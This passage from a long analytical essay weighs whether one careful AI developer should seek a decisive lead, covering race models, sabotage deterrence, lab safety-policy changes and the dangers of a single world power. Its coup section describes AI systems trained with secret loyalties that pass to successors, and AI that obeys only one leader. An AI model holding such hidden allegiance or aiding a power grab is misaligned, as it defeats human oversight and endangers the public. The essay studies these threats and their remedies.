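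Any AI that could stop every other project could also kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. Yudkowsky therefore says that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because if near-human abilities were enough to stop the other projects, people would not need the AI. His argument is less convincing if the AI can assist governments that already have inspectors and armies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, suggested in 2019 that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban, which would stop other projects by treaty instead of by force.

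### The national versions

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China. He fears that China's rulers could use it to conquer other countries and make their power permanent, with robot soldiers and police that would never join a revolt. He wants a lead of about two years, so that the democracies have time to stop for six months at a critical point and work on safety.

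In Aschenbrenner's plan, once the democracies were clearly going to win the AI race, they would offer China and other rivals a deal. The rivals would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return they would share the peaceful benefits and get a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs. He thinks an earlier treaty would be fanciful, because a country that secretly broke it could gain too much.

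Amodei proposed something similar that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which calls it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep the best equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would have less reason to keep competing. If its members made their most important decisions together, the entente would become a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

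Neither national plan depends on selection. Aschenbrenner even wants the democracies to win so that competition can continue, because he does not claim to know the right values and trusts experiment and competition to correct mistakes. But anyone who accepts the first premise should find his settlement incomplete. If the winners promised not to interfere, China could let grasping agents multiply and so outgrow any country that taxed such agents. To prevent this, the winners would have to limit growth inside other countries indefinitely, which is far more intrusive than inspecting them for weapons.

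Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on selection either. He fears that the least careful of half a dozen builders will kill everyone at once, which could happen in the first round. Among these writers, only Alexander makes a case for a single power that would fail if selection turned out to be harmless.

Several of them have changed their emphasis since. Alexander helped write the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, and in one of its two endings an American project races China, loses control of its AI and everyone dies. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but in September 2026 he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on limits on the rate of progress, and governments to attempt wider coordination with authoritarian states. He still supports export controls. In January 2026 he wrote, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, that China was several years behind in producing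 the best chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing power and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national survival and take over the leading labs, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. This matters for the second premise because his two-year lead depended on the government guarding it.

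### How large a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to estimate how large a lead would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. If progress were faster still, he thinks a few months might be enough.

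But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable a rival's missiles and submarines before it used them. Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys each one with 99% probability. If the failures are independent, at least one warhead survives 95% of the time. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the probability for each would have to exceed 99.96%. Missile defence could catch some of the survivors, but the leader would be risking its cities on a system never tried in a nuclear war.

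Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate even if AI progressed gradually. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Such a country couldn't conquer the world of its own time only because its rivals were equally modern. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years would give a project the same advantage as those 30 years.

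A project could get such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries, and each also keeps some discoveries to itself. The project with the most private discoveries is then ahead, even though most of what it knows is public. England tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs could steal from a whole economy over several decades. A single company has less to guard and would need to guard it for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to dominate the world at 30% or more.

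He later found a mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes "My original argument was wrong", because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related by a simple formula:

lead in time = lead in ideas / ideas the rival finds per year

If a rival finds 100 ideas a year, a developer with 300 unshared ideas has a three-year lead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the developer needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If a strong tailwind provides most of the acceleration for both cars, the one in front gains a little distance but loses most of its three seconds. The tailwind represents public discoveries,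 so gradual progress spread over many projects tends to shrink a lead.

A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, part of the original argument could still hold. Suppose a developer is half a year ahead of its nearest rival when both start using AI to speed up their research, and that its research speeds up slightly more than the rival's. The table gives speed as a multiple of today's pace, so 3 means three years' worth of progress in one year.

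| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap after one year, at today's pace | Time the rival needs to cover it | Time until the gap is 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 years | 9 months | about 30 years |
| 10 | 8 | 2.5 years | under 4 months | about 15 years |
| 100 | 80 | 20.5 years | about 3 months | about 18 months |

In the bottom row, the leader is barely three months ahead by the calendar after a year, but its technology is two decades ahead at today's pace of progress. In the middle row, the leader has the same proportional advantage but would need about 15 years to open a 30-year gap, which gives the rival plenty of time to steal or copy its work or recruit its staff. A small edge therefore becomes decisive only if research speeds up enormously. But a developer whose research ran at ten times today's pace while its rival's did not speed up would reach the 30-year gap in a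 little over three years.

Ideas also have to become weapons, factories or laws, which take longer to produce than software. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several powers are more likely than one, partly because he expects each increase in intelligence to yield less than the last and partly because weaker powers would combine against the strongest. Kokotajlo doubts the second point because, he says, research depends on a few unusual people talking face to face, so sharing it among allies is harder than organising a trade embargo. He adds that a coalition that did share its research could itself dominate, which is roughly what Amodei's entente was meant to do.

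The size of the leading developer also matters. Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress, agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight its government if it could capture it through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some underhanded tactics.

### How far ahead anyone is in late 2026

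A careful American developer would first have to pull ahead of the other American developers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, because companies delay releasing their best models. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* describes a week in spring 2026 when leaked documents revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, Mythos, which the company claimed in a draft announcement was far ahead of all others in cyberattack ability. That same week, an unreleased OpenAI model solved three more open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz thought the leading models had stayed level for so long that this needed explaining. Secrecy could hide a lead of several months, but because both companies hold back models, the public cannot tell which is ahead.

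The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank for most of 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind in time the Chinese models are, since the last few points on a test can take longer to gain than all the others.

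In late November, however, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November release date for its next model, GLM-5.5, and might not publish it until early 2027 or later. Its rival Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expected the time between its models to double from the usual six months. The reasons included new American restrictions on computing and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind.

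tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate the abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The same distinction matters if one American company speeds up. Distillation is part of Kokotajlo's tailwind. If most of China's progress comes from American models, a leader that stopped selling its best model would lengthen its lead, at the cost of the revenue that pays for its chips. If most of it is homegrown, going quiet would achieve little. And because many Chinese models are open-weight, a third country or a small company can start from only slightly behind China.

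Computing power gives the United States its largest advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. In a separate comparison in November, Epoch found that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

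China's chip supply will probably not close this gap soon. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply of it as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia around 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures cover new chips from Huawei and leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent overseas.

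A country with less computing power can still compete. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Horinger could perform that many in about a month if its chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's. But China would be unable to run as many experiments, or as many AI researchers, at once. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a large advantage in chips could produce the difference in speed required in the table. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors.

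Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety and calls a two-year lead healthy, and a nine-month lead falls between the two. By Kokotajlo's rule, a nine-month lead would be equivalent to 30 years of industrial-era progress only if technology were advancing 40 times as fast as it did then. The lead would also belong to a country with five main developers, so the government would have to merge them, or one would have to beat the others, before a careful developer held it. On this evidence, a decisive lead looks possible for the United States if AI research accelerates sharply, but no single company has much reason to expect one.

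### The threat of sabotage

An attempt to build a decisive lead might provoke attacks from rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominance. The state could begin with spying, then corrupt training runs, attack power supplies and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres, which are large, fragile and hard to hide. The paper predicts that the threat of such attacks will deter bids for dominance, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It opposes a crash programme to build superintelligence first because China would notice it.

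A project becomes a more tempting target as it gets closer to success. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and counts being dominated as a loss of 100. If an attack would prevent this half the time, it reduces China's expected loss by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. China should attack only if it expects to lose less than 10 from doing so, including from any American retaliation. If the project's chance of success rises to 80%, that threshold rises to 40.

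Aschenbrenner foresaw this. He writes that countries falling behind will have a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent, and his deal is partly meant to avoid such attacks. But he would offer it only once it was clear that the democracies would win, and by then the most useful times for a rival to attack would have passed. The leader could make the offer earlier, but the rival would have to believe that the leader would keep its promises once it no longer needed to. Assadi's two countries bargaining over land face the same problem.

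One reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* is that rivals may not know when to strike. Spies can photograph a new data centre, but the photographs won't show better training methods. If a modest training run can reach the frontier, a government could miss the decisive run or mistake an ordinary one for it. This weakens deterrence, but the leader is still at risk, because a nervous rival might attack a project that posed no threat.

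Sabotage might also fail to stop the leader. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and move its work to other sites, so an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and the leader would harden its defences after the first attempt. Missile strikes on American soil would risk nuclear war, so the threat is hard to believe. Cyberattacks are more believable because a government can deny them, but they would probably delay the leader by only weeks or months. If the lead were nine months, that delay could still let a rival catch up.

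The leader could also strike first, using a superintelligence good enough at hacking to disable its rivals' clusters. Yudkowsky's hypothetical of burning the GPUs is an extreme version of this. The threat of sabotage could therefore protect either the leader or the laggard, depending on who can attack more effectively at the crucial moment, and a state that expects to lose that advantage has a reason to act sooner.

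Openness might calm both sides, because a government that can see its rival's research has less cause to attack out of fear. Kokotajlo now favours it, and in a Lawfare podcast he discussed how the AI Futures Project's 2040 plan would have the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other. Such transparency would also make it harder for either government to keep private the ideas on which a decisive lead depends.

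For someone worried about selection, successful deterrence has mixed results. It prevents a careful developer from taking a decisive lead and leaves several armed powers still competing through their companies and AI agents. But those powers would have a strong shared reason to negotiate limits, and Hendrycks himself now calls for a pause.

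## Why a race may undo the careful developer

The case for a decisive lead depends on a careful developer being able to win a race and remain careful. But a race selects among developers, much as customers selected among the freight companies. If safety work takes time, staff or chips, developers that do less of it move faster. A careful developer may fall behind, or it may keep up by becoming less careful, and in either case the developer that takes the decisive lead is not a careful one.

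### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

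A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

In one version of the race, two teams have µ = 1 and enmity 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff, where s is its safety level. The cut also makes a safe outcome one percentage point less likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting whenever s is above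 0.5. Both teams cut until they reach 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each then has a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both had kept full precautions.

In general, s = µ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams and s is capped at 1, which means full safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose by taking risks.

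If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. In the two-team case, each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader can set its safety at its lead over second place divided by e. The lead averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

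The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, and so does a higher µ, because skimping on safety then gains a team little compared with being good at building AI. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams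 and about 1.3% with five.

A later paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), applies the model to a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such a promise should have much the same effect as lower enmity between teams, since a losing team would still gain something from a rival's success.

All the teams in this model have the same values, so it has no careful developer. Suppose instead that one of two teams always takes full precautions while its rival keeps a safety level of 0.5. The careful team wins only if its capability is at least 0.5 higher, which happens in one race out of eight. Against four rivals with the five-team safety level of 0.2, it would win about once in 16,000 races.

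If the rival knows that the careful team will never cut its precautions, it has less reason to cut its own. The rival's best safety level is then about 0.82, the careful team wins a third of the races, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team's chance of winning safely also rises from 25% to 33%. But once it had convinced its rival, it could secretly lower its own safety level to about 0.7 and raise that chance to about 43%. A sensible rival would suspect this, so a reputation for care does little unless others can check the team's precautions.

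### Races over many rounds

In Armstrong's model, teams work out their best choice and race once. In evolutionary models, developers race repeatedly and copy whoever does better, which is closer to how selection works. *To regulate or not* (2019) compares developers that always follow safety precautions, developers that never do, and conditional ones that are safe only if their rivals are. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same kind of race. It assumes that the more often the winner skipped precautions, the more likely a disaster is, and that risk-takers lose everything if one happens.

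A simplified version shows how unsafe developers can spread. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, so they collect prizes 1.5 times as often, but lose each prize to a disaster with probability p. Two safe rivals earn 0.5 each. An unsafe developer earns 1.5 × (1 − p) against a safe one, which gets nothing, and 0.75 × (1 − p) against another unsafe one. When p is above 33%, everyone earns more if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But in a field split evenly between the two types, the safe type earns more only when p is above 78%. If p is between 33% and 78%, developers in that field who copy the higher-earning type will become unsafe, although they would all earn more if everyone were safe.

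When p is below 33%, these developers would all do better by skipping precautions, so a penalty on every unsafe developer would slow useful work. The models leave out harm to bystanders, who might well prefer the penalty. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews the option of punishing only developers that voluntarily promised to be safe and broke the promise. In the models, this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour without holding back useful innovation. In practice, a reckless developer could promise nothing, so governments would have to reward promises, perhaps with contracts.

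Larger fields are worse here too, because a developer that never takes precautions wins, and a larger field is more likely to include one. *To regulate or not* also considers the chance that somebody will expose unsafe work. Unconditional safety holds out against unsafe rivals over a wider range of risks than conditional safety does when that chance is high, but conditional safety does better when it is low.

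In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe steps, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe ones. Raising the maximum personal risk of disaster to 60% or even 90% did not reduce unsafe choices by a statistically significant amount. People in a game have far less to lose than a company's leaders, but the result suggests that a developer's caution while ahead is a poor guide to how it would act if it fell behind.

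*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Gan, presents the most recent model, in which developers compete through speed instead of skimping on safety. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable, while the share for safety research stays fixed. A lab that speeds up gets all of the extra chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months in the model and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three labs would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Gan bases these figures on a scenario by the AI Futures Project and offers them as illustrations, not forecasts.

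Gan finds that if every lab raised the share it spends on safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Slowing down would help much more, but if one lab slowed to the coordinated pace by itself, the industry would get only part of the benefit, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

The effect of openness on a race depends on what the labs share. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because a lab that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that this would also give the research to anyone outside the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can adjust their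 speed at every moment, and there hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace. Secrecy may therefore make a single race between strangers less dangerous, but it makes it harder for rivals to keep an agreement.

### What developers promised and what they changed

If racing changes careful developers, their published safety rules should loosen as competition grows. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they require. OpenAI said in the announcement that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".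 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and of a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic went further. In October 2024 it reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to stop training if a model's abilities outran its safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the one that paused would be less able to study safety. Anthropic adds that this situation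 "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

That admission fits Bostrom's prediction that powers which expect to be outcompeted will give things up in advance, but it does not prove that competition made Anthropic less careful. The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, although GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers saw a broken promise, and that some concluded no lab's commitments are worth anything. Whether or not Anthropic broke a promise, a rival deciding whether to hold back will not be reassured by commitments that can be withdrawn under pressure if it expects such pressure.

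Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can make one too.

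These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to. The commitments also apply only to models that can replace its research staff at competitive cost, or that appear to have caused a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the second test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

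The companies' actions later in 2026 look better than their earlier promises. OpenAI halted frontier training twice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for its new monitoring at about 20%. No published rule had forced OpenAI to act on a particular date, and Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait for new models nine months after dropping its pledge. Shock and public attention can therefore counteract competition, at least for a while. OpenAI evidently doesn't expect this to last without shared rules. In a post of 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it asked for such rules, describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage and arguing that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

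### How much speed caution costs

People who want a careful developer to race anyway have three replies, all of which depend on how much being careful slows the developer down.

A lead can give a developer room to take precautions. In Armstrong's model, when every team knows its position in the race, a leader with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3, and a lead of 1 would allow full precautions. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead for this reason. But the model assigns leads by chance, before teams choose their safety levels. A real developer has to build its lead while others chase it, and one way to do that is to skimp on safety. It must also recognise when it is far enough ahead to stop. Because leading companies hold back their best models, Anthropic's requirement of clear evidence about competitors will be hard to meet.

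Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much caution would delay a lab. A lab that moved a fifth of its research computing to monitoring would finish an 18-month takeoff only about 1.3 months late, because its total computing power keeps growing. Moving half would delay it by about four months. A country nine months ahead could accept either delay and keep its lead, but for an American company roughly level with its rivals, even six weeks might decide the race. Gan's slower pace under a common rule takes an extra 51 months, which is longer than any lead on record.

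Another reply is that careful firms can raise standards for everyone. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. If several developers did this, a cheap improvement at one would spread to the others, and selection by imitation would favour safety. Expensive safeguards would not spread this way because the promise excludes them, and Anthropic does not commit to delaying its models even for cheap ones. The small extension of Armstrong's model also supports this reply, because in it a rival that believes in the other team's restraint becomes safer itself.

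The last reply is that abstaining leaves the field to worse developers. Armstrong's formulas seem to contradict this. At enmity 1, four teams who know nothing of their capabilities have a 75% chance of disaster and five have 80%, so a team that stays out makes the race safer. But the formulas assume that all teams are alike. If the fifth team took full precautions and was somehow just as fast, it would win a fifth of the races safely, and the chance of disaster would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. So joining the race helps if caution barely slows the newcomer, and makes things worse if the newcomer has to skimp on precautions like everyone else to have any chance of winning. A newcomer that starts out careful may not know whether it will have to skimp.

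### Telling which developer is careful

An outsider who accepted all three replies would still have to choose a developer to support, and each developer has reasons to think it should be the one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this belief the Saviour's Trap. For example, two developers might each think their own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and their rival's has a 30% chance. Each could cut its own risk to 5% by waiting a year, but expects the other to launch first if it does. Both therefore launch now, preferring 10% to 30%, although their estimates cannot both be right. Sincerity does not prevent this, because developers move faster the more firmly they believe in their own care.

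Published documents do little to show which developer is the careful one. Anthropic has its policy, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection from research to release. It is also easy to support a slowdown. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition for pacing, but the petition bound nobody to slow down.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose one developer runs a 2% risk of catastrophe with each new model and another runs 10%. After five models each, the careful one has a 90% chance of having avoided catastrophe and the reckless one 59%. If neither has had a catastrophe, their records look the same, so someone who began with no idea which was the careful one would still have none. Smaller accidents are more informative, but a developer that looks harder for its own accidents will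 report more of them.

Outsiders sometimes can't establish even simple facts about an AI company. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts. A foreign government has little hope of judging how well a team works if reporters and the company disagree about whether it exists.

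The most useful evidence that a developer is careful is what it gives up. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a test in a piece that Willison (2026) reproduced in June. He said a leading lab that says it wants a slowdown should stop using its best model for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. Howard opposes slowing self-improving AI and would rather open it up to as many people as possible, so he offered the test mainly to expose what he saw as inconsistency at Anthropic. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, which is wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But a lab that accepted the rule would give up a real advantage, and few reckless developers would do that. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small sacrifice of the same kind.

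Outside reviewers can check things that public gestures don't show. Anthropic's policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish criticism. But the company chooses the reviewers, with approval from the trust that helps oversee it, and must hold a full review only when the public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision about risk, although the board and the trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. A reviewer with this access could judge whether Anthropic was careful in 2026, but nobody could yet tell whether it would still be careful if a rival were a month ahead.

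## What could go wrong under a single world power

Even if a careful developer wins the race and stays careful, the case for a decisive lead still depends on its last premise, that the order this developer sets up will be better than continued competition. Critics of world government have long feared that it would become a tyranny nobody could overthrow, or that it would decay without rivals. The selection argument adds the worry that competition could continue inside the single power.

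### Why a world tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan explained in a 2005 Econlib post why a world state might be unusually hard to get rid of. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich ended in defeat after less than 13 years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident.

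Caplan argues that totalitarian rule outlives a leader only if the next one believes in it. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn about the outside world to avoid falling dangerously far behind, but what they learn demoralises them. A world state has no neighbours, so it could bring up successors who had never seen an alternative. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. Assadi notes that indefinite life extension might help solve it.

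Suppose, for illustration, that each leader rules for 25 years and one new leader in three relaxes the regime. The chance that the regime survives ten successions, or 250 years, is (2/3)^10, which is under 2%. If only one new leader in twenty relaxed it because there were no rivals, the chance would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. A highly simplified calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both figures are guesses, and both include the possibility that no world government ever forms, so they understate the risk of creating one. If a world government had a 25% chance of forming and were the only route to lasting global tyranny, Caplan's 5%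 would imply a 20% chance that a world government would become a lasting tyranny. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who shares Caplan's fear, has guessed that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

A world government could do a lot of harm without becoming totalitarian. People who dislike their government can now sometimes move to another country. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would remove this option, and that voters, who already know too little about what national governments do, would find a global one even harder to judge.

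One reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a would-be dictator needs a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have none. This is only slightly reassuring, since Stalin used supposed enemies at home for the same purpose. Another reader observed that officials already disregard written limits on their power and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

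### Coups with fewer people

Twentieth-century dictators needed millions of people to obey them. In 2025 Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power with less help. Tom Davidson, who worked on the report, discusses three ways this could happen in the Future of Life Institute's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* and estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years.

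One route is singular loyalty, where a president or chief executive replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only that person. Another is secret loyalty, where somebody trains a hidden allegiance into AI systems that other people then deploy, perhaps in an army. Those systems could pass the allegiance on if they help build the next generation. The third is exclusive access, where a few people keep AI abilities in strategy, persuasion or weapons design to themselves.

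The need for accomplices has been a strong protection against coups. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, and one refusal does not always stop them, but needing fewer people still helps them greatly.

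*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 essay, applies this to the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, a group able to hack enough of them could settle a constitutional crisis in its favour, since successful coups have often depended more on timing than on large forces. Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The essay calls this sensible, but points out that one private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could protect themselves against a weapon.

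A developer with a decisive lead would, by definition, have exclusive access to the most capable AI. It would probably also run much of its work with AI systems that took orders from its leaders, and few outsiders would be able to check those systems for hidden loyalties. The danger would therefore exist even if everyone at the company meant well when it took the lead. Forethought's remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties, having AI systems refuse to help with coups, and sharing powerful abilities among several bodies that can check one another. A careful developer could adopt all three without slowing down much, though each additional body with access is another place from which a rival could steal the model.

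### Whether a limited singleton is enough

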